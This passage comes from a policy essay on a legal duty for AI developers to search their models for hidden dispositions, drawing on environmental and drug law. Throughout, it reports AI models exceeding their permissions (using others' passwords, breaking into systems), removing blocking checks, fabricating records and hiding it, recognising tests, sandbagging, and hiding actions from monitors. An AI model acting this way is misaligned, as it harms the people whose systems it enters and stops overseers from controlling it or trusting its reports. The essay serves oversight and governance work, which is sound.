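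By October 1999, about 670 organisations had used the policy to disclose actual or possible violations at more than 2,700 facilities. In *Big Field, Small Potatoes* (2004), Pfaff and Sanchirico compared these violations with the ones the EPA found itself and concluded that the typical self-reported violation was minor. Many concerned reporting and record-keeping. Companies may have found only small problems, or they may have found larger ones and not disclosed them. It is hard to tell which from the EPA's records, because they don't show what companies left out.

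### Which assumptions fail for AI models?

The designs compare as follows:

| Law | Who searches | How far | Who pays | What the searcher gains |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| House sales in California | Broker | A careful visual inspection | Broker | Protection from negligence claims |
| Lead paint | Buyer, if willing | Whatever the buyer can test in ten days | Buyer | A chance to withdraw or bargain |
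| Contaminated land | Buyer | Listed inquiries, within reasonable time and cost | Buyer | A defence against clean-up costs |
| REACH | Manufacturer or importer | Listed tests, mainly by volume | Companies registering the substance | Permission to sell |
| Section 505(o)(3) | Manufacturer | The study the FDA orders | Manufacturer | Continued sales without penalties |
| Audit Policy | Any company that chooses to | As far as the company likes | Company | Lower penalties |

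All of these laws depend on a recognised way to search. The land rule accepts a published industry procedure, ASTM E1527-21, as a way to comply. REACH relies on standard laboratory tests, and the FDA can draw on decades of experience with clinical trials. Competent people who follow the same procedure should reach similar results, and a regulator can tell whether they followed it.

AI developers have methods like this for some dispositions, such as using paired CVs to test hiring software for age bias. Counting how often a chatbot flatters its users isn't much harder. But there is no accepted procedure for finding a tendency that appears only after several days of work, let alone one that disappears when the model recognises a test. The uneven *AuditBench* results suggest that even a published procedure might work on one model and fail on another.

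The laws also rely on products behaving the same way whether or not someone is testing them. Soil and paint do, but Volkswagen's diesel cars had software that recognised official emissions tests and reduced pollution during them. On the road, some of the cars emitted up to 40 times the permitted amount of nitrogen oxides. Investigators could eventually find this software in the code because engineers had deliberately written it. If an AI model learns during training to recognise tests, investigators may have nothing as readable as Volkswagen's code to examine.

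Test results can also go out of date. A drug stays chemically the same for decades, so a six-year study is still worth finishing, but a developer may replace an AI model within a year or change its behaviour overnight with an update. The land rule requires the buyer to redo the interviews, records search and site visit if they are more than 180 days old at purchase. For a model that changes every few weeks, 180 days would be far too long. But AI tests can be much faster than drug trials, because a developer doesn't have to recruit patients and can run 10,000 short trials in a day.

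People buying houses or land investigate with their own money at stake, and they can walk away if they find a problem. An AI developer usually has to investigate its own model, after it has already paid for the training. The closest precedents in this respect are REACH and the drug studies, where the seller also investigates its own product. In both cases, companies submitted incomplete files or started studies late, and kept selling in the meantime. AI developers may behave better, but a legislature shouldn't assume they will.

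Reducing penalties, as the Audit Policy does, would do little for a developer that is afraid of what it might find. A latent disposition usually doesn't violate any law, so there is often no penalty to reduce. Regulators can't waive the $400 million cost of a delayed launch or stop injured users from suing. They are also unlikely to discover the disposition on their own before it hurts someone, so the developer lacks the fear of being caught that makes companies confess.

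The "data gap" rule for land is easier to apply to AI, because it works even where the search method is poor. The professional has to know that records are missing, but not what they contain. Similarly, a developer could report the gaps in its testing without knowing what the testing missed.

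## What could a duty to investigate demand of an AI developer?

A law requiring AI developers to investigate would have to specify which dispositions they must look for, when they must look, what methods they must use, and when they may stop. It would also have to give outsiders a way to check the search. Developers have tried voluntary versions of most of these rules, and a legislature could borrow from them.

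Suppose a developer has trained a model that can code for days at a time. When the model gets stuck, it sometimes logs in with other people's passwords, and nobody at the company knows this.

### Which dispositions must it look for?

The simplest duty would list the dispositions that a developer must test for. OpenAI's *How we measure alignment* describes tests of whether the company's GPT-6.2 models bypass restrictions, mislead users about obstacles, exceed their permissions, carry out unauthorised requests from other AI agents, or break OpenAI's written rules for its models. A test for exceeded permissions might well reveal a model using other people's passwords. A regulator can easily check whether a developer has tested for everything on such a list, but a list from early 2025 might have left out flattery, as OpenAI's own tests did.

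A legislature could instead give developers criteria and let them write the list. Under *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025), OpenAI tracks a dangerous capability only if the risk is plausible, measurable, severe, new, and either instantaneous or irremediable. "Measurable" makes sense for a company setting thresholds for its own tests. In a legal duty it would reward ignorance, because the harder a disposition was to measure, the less a developer would have to investigate it. OpenAI put sandbagging, a model's deliberate underperformance, in a separate research category because it did not yet meet the criteria. By August 2026 the company was rewriting the framework, according to The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI To Rewrite Preparedness Framework, Pauses Frontier RL Training*.

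The most useful duty would probably combine a short official list of severe dispositions with an open-ended search. OpenAI already runs such searches with AI agents that act as auditors. An auditor agent sets up a task, watches how the model responds, changes the task and tries again. These agents have caught models using other people's credentials, removing checks that blocked their progress, and inventing replacement records without telling the user. When a finding exposes a gap in its fixed tests, OpenAI writes a new test. A law could require developers to do the same, so that every later search for that disposition takes less work.

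### When must it look?

A duty to investigate may need to begin during development. OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face during internal tests, so a duty that began at release would have come too late. Kierans, Rittichier and colleagues (2025) argue more generally in *Catastrophic Liability* that the danger from the most capable models starts in development, since a model could escape or be stolen before anyone buys it.

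Company policies have moved in this direction. In May 2026, OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* applied its risk assessment to released models and only in some cases to internal use. By November, OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) described one safety review before a model moves from research to use by staff and another before public release. The coding model would need a search at the first review, because its first users would be engineers whose systems contain many passwords. That search could be smaller than the one before release if the company closely monitors how its staff use the model.

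It is harder to decide which later changes should require a new search. OpenAI ran some safety evaluations on near-final versions of its o1 model instead of the final one. CNBC's *OpenAI will show how models do on hallucination tests and 'illicit advice'* reports that Johannes Heidecke, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said the remaining changes were too minor to make the model significantly more intelligent. That is a reasonable answer about capabilities, but dispositions can change without much gain in capability, as when the GPT-4o update made that model more flattering. A law could require inexpensive repeat tests after every change, and a full search if the results shift noticeably or if the developer gives the model new tools or longer tasks.

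A warning sign should also trigger a search, even if nobody has been hurt. In September 2026, OpenAI adopted a framework for reporting misalignment that lets it disclose incidents that caused no harm and aren't part of a pattern. In one of its first six reports, a model had left itself instructions to invent missing financial data and hide this from the user. OpenAI cautioned that the reports did not indicate how often such things happen, according to Hürriyet Daily News' *OpenAI reveals six new cases of AI misbehavior, vows transparency*. A developer could find out by searching for more cases.

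A low threshold will trigger the duty often. When California sued OpenAI in November 2026, the state's attorney general cited 80 incidents that he said showed a loss of control (ITPro, *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*). The duty would therefore have to let a developer group similar incidents and investigate them together. It could set a short deadline for a first look, like the ten working days in American product-safety law, and a longer one for the full search. Even ten working days is too long if the model is still running. Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* (2026) reports that OpenAI expects its teams to pause suspicious activity if they can't show within 30 minutes that an alert about a likely breach of a critical security boundary is false.

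### A fixed list of tests or the best current methods?

With a fixed list, developers know what they have to do and inspectors know what to check, but the list goes out of date quickly. OpenAI notes that a test environment may seem realistic to one generation of models and obviously artificial to the next.

A duty to use the best current methods would keep up with research, but researchers disagree about which methods are sound. In July 2025 the UK's AI Security Institute criticised tests for scheming, which check whether a model secretly works against its developer or users. Many of these tests relied on anecdotes and had no hypotheses or control conditions, according to Transformer's *Are AI scheming evaluations broken?*. A law that required the best methods of the time might have required these tests.

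A legislature could avoid part of this problem by setting standards for how developers test. For the coding model, a developer might test whether it uses other people's passwords more often when its own login fails, with the same tasks run with a working login as a control. If the model misused passwords equally often in both conditions, the failed login would not be the cause, and the developer would have to look for another trigger.

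The developer should also have to check whether its tests predict real behaviour. OpenAI compared the two and found, surprisingly, that models that often reasoned about what a test was for respected warnings more often in real use than in comparable tests. The tests therefore overstated how often these models would ignore a warning. But models that did better in the tests still tended to do better in use, so the tests helped to show which models were safer.

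A comparison of this kind can be enough to stop a release, even if the developer doesn't know the true rate of deception. According to thezvi's *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned*, OpenAI withheld GPT-6.1 Astra in September 2026 after it did worse than its predecessor in tests of deception and of staying within the task a user had authorised.

A sensible compromise would be a minimum list of tests that an official body updates every few months, plus a duty to add any others a particular model needs. Google, OpenAI and Anthropic plan to set up a standards body by early 2027 that could supply the list, although companies that write their own tests have a reason to make them easy. OpenAI has also proposed international technical standards, but it doesn't intend them as a system of licences or compulsory tests before release, according to InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει διεθνή πρότυπα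 ασφάλειας για τα προηγμένα μοντέλα AI* (2026), so governments would have to impose any such requirements.

### What may outside evaluators see?

The most ambitious form of outside checking is the embedded evaluator, a researcher from another organisation who works inside the company with access similar to an employee's. Anthropic pledged in September 2026 to admit such evaluators, and OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised the same, but the two companies have so far delivered quite different things.

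On 15 October Anthropic announced that six METR employees had company computers, office space and roughly the same access to internal systems as Anthropic's own risk-assessment teams. The METR employees can't see customer data, legally privileged information or the architecture of the models. Anthropic can't veto what METR publishes about Anthropic's risks, incidents and practices. Anthropic can require narrow redactions, but METR may criticise them publicly, according to Reuters' *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push*.

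Anthropic thinks evaluators need expertise, independence from the company, enough access, and freedom to publish. Those four conditions would be a good start for a statute. Infobae's *Anthropic concede a una ONG acceso de empleado* (2026) reports that Anthropic likens its arrangement with an NGO to bank supervision, in which regulators station examiners inside the largest banks. The comparison is too generous, because a bank can't choose its examiners or ask them to leave.

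Anthropic's other evaluators have less freedom. The biosecurity organisation SecureBio needs the company's approval to publish. Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue* points out that Anthropic pays the consultancy Accenture directly for its work and already runs a joint business group with it. A group of evaluators has argued in an open letter that embedded evaluators shouldn't have other significant business with the companies they assess.

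OpenAI signed agreements with four organisations on 16 November. thezvi, in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, goes through the terms:

| Evaluator | What it examines at OpenAI | Main limits |
|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Whether models could secretly work against the company, and whether anyone would notice | Four months; needs OpenAI's confirmation or independent evidence to publish what employees tell it |
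| METR | Misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement-learning run, a stage of training in which a model learns from rewards | One training run; a wider review of monitoring is not yet agreed |
| Transluce | The quality and coverage of OpenAI's alignment tests | Six weeks; can't publish results about models that only OpenAI uses |
| Goodfire | What happens inside models during training | Reports mainly to OpenAI's own researchers |

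OpenAI also chooses which of its employees Apollo may talk to and can withhold information for security or commercial reasons, according to Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026). Mother Jones and thezvi conclude that this arrangement falls short of Altman's promise, and their conclusion is hard to dispute. Even so, the evaluators will see unreleased models, training data and monitoring records, which ordinary customers cannot see.

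None of the four assessments checks whether OpenAI follows its own safety rules. By contrast, *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) calls for outsiders to assess safety and security practices at leading companies. An evaluator of the coding model should be able to find out that a manager cancelled the five-day tests, as well as run such tests.

A statute could set the terms that companies now negotiate with outside evaluators. METR has asked for private interviews with staff, prompt publication, and openness about redactions and limits on access. Evaluators also need a right to return and check that weaknesses have been fixed. METR and Redwood Research found a weakness in OpenAI's systems that agents could have used to hide hundreds of their actions from monitors. OpenAI told the two groups it had patched all the weaknesses that affected its production safeguards,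 but they had not verified the fixes, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026).

### When may the developer stop?

No search can cover everything a model might do, so the duty has to specify when the developer may stop searching. An economist would let the developer stop once the next stage of the search would cost more than the harm it is expected to prevent.

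Suppose the developer thinks there is a 4% chance that its coding model misuses passwords. If it does, releasing it would cause $500 million more harm than fixing it would cost. A week of searching costs $2 million and has a 30% chance of finding the disposition if it is there. The first week's expected benefit is 4% × 30% × $500 million, or $6 million. Every week without a finding makes the disposition less likely, so the following week is worth less:

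| Week | Chance of the disposition at the start of the week | Expected benefit of searching | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4.0% | $6.0 million | $2 million |
| 2 | 2.8% | $4.3 million | $2 million |
| 3 | 2.0% | $3.0 million | $2 million |
| 4 | 1.4% | $2.1 million | $2 million |
| 5 | 1.0% | $1.5 million | $2 million |

If the developer has found nothing after four weeks, it should stop. There is still about a 1% chance that the model misuses passwords, which amounts to $5 million of expected harm.

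Nobody knows the numbers in this calculation. If the developer starts from 1% instead of 4%, the first week of searching is worth only $1.5 million, so it shouldn't search at all. If it starts from 10%, it should search for six weeks. Two competent engineers could easily disagree by that much. If the developer starts from 4% but the harm is $5 billion, it should search for ten weeks instead of four.

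The rule's dependence on the chance of detection causes a worse problem. Suppose the model usually recognises the tests, so that a week of searching has only a 3% chance of finding the disposition. A developer that knows this shouldn't start, because the first week is worth just $600,000. The rule therefore excuses a developer from searching because its tools are bad. A developer that wrongly believes the chance is 30% will search for four weeks and conclude that the risk has fallen to 1%, when it is about 3.6%.

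The developer can also distort the answer by choosing what to count as a cost. If it adds $10 million of lost revenue for each week the search delays the launch, even the first week of searching isn't worthwhile. But much of that revenue isn't a loss to society, because customers can buy later or from a competitor.

A legislature could reduce these problems by requiring a minimum search whatever the result of the calculation. For anything beyond the minimum, the developer would write down a range for each number in the calculation before it starts, and use the cautious end if the possible harm is severe. An outside evaluator could estimate the chance of detecting a dangerous disposition by planting similar ones in copies of the model, although the results may not carry over to natural dispositions.

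Allowing a developer to stop searching also shouldn't mean allowing it to release the model. If the tools are so poor that another week of searching would be pointless, the developer has learned very little about how dangerous its model is.

### The search report

When the Chinese company DeepSeek released its V3.2 model in December 2025, the accompanying documentation didn't mention any safety tests. Transformer's *The problem with DeepSeek* notes that outsiders couldn't tell whether the company had skipped the tests or merely kept the results to itself. A search report would prevent this confusion by making the developer describe what it did not do as well as what it did. For the coding model, it might look like this:

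| Part | What the developer reports | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Methods | Version of the model, hypotheses, controls, number of trials, and any training on the tests | "We ran 2,000 tasks on the release version. In half of them, the model's login failed." |
| Coverage | Which dispositions, uses, languages and lengths of task the tests included | "Our longest test lasted eight hours. Customers can run tasks for five days." |
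| Null results | What the developer looked for and didn't find, and how common it could still be | "We saw no misuse of passwords in 1,000 tasks with a failed login. A rate above 0.3% is unlikely in tasks like these." |
| Known blind spots | Tests that the developer skipped, abandoned or couldn't design, with reasons | "The model mentioned that it might be in a test in 12% of tasks. We don't know how often it suspected this silently." |

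The entry on coverage may be the most valuable, because a customer who plans to run five-day tasks learns that nobody has tested them.

*Responsible Reporting for Frontier AI Development* (Kolt, Anderljung and colleagues, 2024) proposes much of this content. Developers would report near misses, safety procedures that failed or that the company didn't adopt, and evaluation results with the underlying code and data. Kierans and colleagues would add the reasons for decisions that trade safety against other goals. They cite research on Japan's nuclear industry before the Fukushima disaster, where formal procedures coexisted with "strategic overlooking" of uncomfortable knowledge. If a manager at the AI company cancels the five-day tests to save money, the report should include the decision and the reason.

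Some of this information is too sensitive to publish, because a detailed description of a test could help people cheat on it and a description of a weakness could help attackers. Kolt and colleagues would give governments everything, including details of how developers train their models. Independent experts and other developers would receive only information about risks and safeguards, and a developer would have to contribute its own reports to see anyone else's. If one company discovered the password problem, its competitors could test for it within weeks.

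Kolt and colleagues focus on having developers report information they already have. Their proposal would create a duty to investigate only if the law also required developers to run some of the tests whose results they report.

### Safety cases

A regulator could also require the developer to argue that its model is safe enough. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) defines a safety case as a structured, defensible argument that a system is acceptably safe to deploy in a given context. Engineers in other safety-critical industries have long used such arguments. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) extends the idea to decisions about whether to develop a model.

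For the coding model, the main claim might be that the model won't get into other people's accounts. The developer could support this with tests in which the model left passwords alone. The developer could also show that the model works in a closed environment that contains no passwords except its own. The second argument holds even if the tests missed the disposition, so a safety case is more useful than a search report when the tests are weak.

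In its work at OpenAI, Apollo will examine four claims that together form such an argument: that training gave models no incentive to subvert the company's controls, that strong tests don't elicit subversion, that models haven't attempted it during internal use, and that their reasoning would reveal it. If their reasoning wouldn't reveal subversion, the absence of known attempts is much weaker evidence that none occurred.

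In September 2026, OpenAI published *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*. Its guidelines for safety cases cover containment, monitoring and training methods that don't reward cheating. OpenAI recommends tracking how often models recognise tests and setting thresholds that block further work. It also recommends keeping records of what agents do that nobody can alter, so that investigators can rely on them after an incident.

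The guidelines apply only to reinforcement learning, not to the use of a finished model. OpenAI called safety cases an "aspirational north star" and conceded that making them as rigorous for AI as for aviation or nuclear power would be difficult, according to The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer*. By 18 November, the company said it had added safety cases to its own process. When a safety case is voluntary, the developer still decides whether its own argument is good enough. Under a legal duty, a regulator or an independent evaluator could reject that argument.

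### What should a good search be worth in court?

Suppose the developer does the required search and finds nothing. After release, the model uses a stolen password to enter a hospital's computers, and a patient is injured because her records are unavailable.

Under a safe harbour, a person harmed by an AI system couldn't sue the developer for negligence if it had run the tests the law prescribes. This would give developers a strong reason to run those tests, but not to search any further. If the legislature's tests turned out to be poor, the injured person would bear the loss.

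Under a presumption of care, the court would assume that the developer had acted reasonably unless the plaintiff proved otherwise. She might do that by showing that competitors were already running five-day tests. If the search had no special legal effect, the jury would weigh the report with the other evidence. The developer might then fear that listing what its tests could miss would mostly help the people suing it.

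The presumption of care seems the best of these options, as long as it covers only the dispositions and conditions that the developer actually examined. A developer that hides a result or ignores a finding should lose it. If a developer didn't search, the law could also presume that a search would have found the disposition. That would help injured people who can't prove what the missing test would have shown. The presumption of care would make little difference under the EU's product liability rules, because a developer can be liable there even if it was careful.

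Kierans and colleagues suggest another possible reward, a limit on liability. The Price-Anderson Act of 1957 caps American nuclear operators' liability for an accident at the maximum insurance available to the industry. Kierans and colleagues think a similar cap, with federal certification, could persuade AI developers to document their safety work thoroughly. They acknowledge that a cap doesn't reduce the possible damage. A cap would also weaken the developer's reason to prevent the largest disasters, so certification would have to make up for that.

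### Objections

A duty to investigate could make people trust a model more than they should. Alex Mallen of Redwood Research told NPR that it is very difficult to ensure that test results mean much outside the test settings (*This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe*, 2026). Outside reviews also have weaknesses. The researchers who investigated the Hugging Face attack spent six days at OpenAI and had so much material that they delegated much of the analysis to AI agents, which they considered less reliable than human researchers.

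The search report addresses part of this objection because it lists the search's blind spots next to its results. A legislature could also prohibit developers from advertising a completed search as proof of safety. But most users will never read the report, so the objection is still a good reason not to issue certificates or seals of approval.

Developers, even well-meaning ones, might also train their models to pass the required tests. Suppose the developer of the coding model finds the password problem and retrains the model on the same tasks that revealed it. The model may learn to leave passwords alone in those tasks but still take them in others.

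To guard against this, an outside evaluator could keep some tests secret and use them only for a final check. It would have to replace them regularly, because a developer that keeps submitting new versions until one passes is effectively training on the secret tests. Another useful precaution, from OpenAI's guidelines, is to keep a model's chain of thought from the automated graders that reward it during training, since the model might otherwise learn to hide its intentions.

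A large company can afford the four-week search in the example, but $8 million would bankrupt many start-ups. METR's *AI Safety Framework for Pre-Frontier AI*, a template for companies whose models are not among the most capable, begins with cheap preliminary evaluations. A statute could do the same and require the full search only when a model approaches a dangerous level of capability. A start-up that adapts another developer's model could rely on that developer's search report and test only what it has changed.

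Capability is an imperfect threshold, though, because even a fairly weak chatbot can encourage a vulnerable person to starve herself. Even a small developer should therefore test for common harms of that kind, which it can do with a few hundred conversations. Monitoring after release is also easier to afford than it sounds, because much of its cost grows with use. OpenAI estimates that its expanded monitoring adds about 20% to the cost of the computing it monitors.

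In the United States, developers could argue that a compulsory report violates their freedom of speech. The Supreme Court held in *Zauderer* (1985) that the government may require businesses to include "purely factual and uncontroversial" information in their advertising if the requirement is reasonable and not unduly burdensome. Opinions get more protection. In 2024 the Ninth Circuit blocked a California law that would have made online businesses assess and report how their services might harm children, because it required them to give opinions on a contested subject. The court ruled this way even though the companies would have sent the reports only to the state.

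A search report is less open to legal challenge if it sticks to facts. "We ran 1,000 tasks and saw no misuse of passwords" is a factual statement, while "Our model poses a low risk to society" is an opinion, and a safety case consists largely of such judgements. A legislature could reduce the risk of a challenge by requiring the tests and a factual record of them, and by making the safety case a condition of some benefit, such as the presumption of care. Courts haven't yet decided how these rules apply to AI developers, so this approach might still be struck down.

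Finally, regulators may not understand the reports they receive. Kolt and colleagues agree that most governments would have to build the necessary technical skill, though some already have a good deal of it. OpenAI's *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025) describes how the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation found two previously unknown security flaws in ChatGPT Agent that year and combined them with a technique for hijacking AI agents, producing an attack that worked about half the time.

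The shortage of people is more worrying. METR has struggled to hire enough researchers, and its chief executive, Beth Barnes, is concerned that the number of independent evaluators isn't growing fast enough, according to Business Standard's *What is METR, the US-based nonprofit evaluating frontier AI systems?*. A regulator could therefore begin with the few developers whose models could do the most damage. If it applied the full duty to hundreds of companies at once, most would probably get a superficial review.

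### If no search could find it

Suppose the coding model misuses passwords only when it is confident that nobody is testing it, and no existing method can reveal this. The developer can do everything described so far and still release the model without knowing that it misuses passwords.

Strict liability would still make the developer compensate the people its model hurts, but only up to what the company can pay.

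Compulsory insurance would make more money available for compensation. An insurer could also demand the search report and charge more for large blind spots. But insurers normally rely on accidents being spread out, so that premiums from many customers pay for the few who have one. If a thousand hospitals use the same model, one dangerous disposition could affect all of them in the same week. Insurers might therefore refuse cover or limit it to a small amount, and the government would have to decide who pays for the rest.

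Restricting what the model can do is the only one of these remedies that works before anyone is hurt. OpenAI now trains its most capable models without live internet access, because it can't yet fully rely on their alignment to prevent harm. The coding model's developer could give it only the passwords it needs for each job and block every other login, without having to know whether the disposition exists. Such restrictions make the model less useful, and they fail if the developer publishes the weights, since anyone could then run the model without them. They also do little about a chatbot that gives dangerous advice, because the harm comes from the conversation itself. The developer would instead have to restrict who may use the chatbot or for what.

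The developer can also tell customers that it doesn't know whether the model behaves differently when its input shows no sign of a test. This general warning is more useful if the developer also recommends precautions, such as not giving the model passwords it doesn't need.
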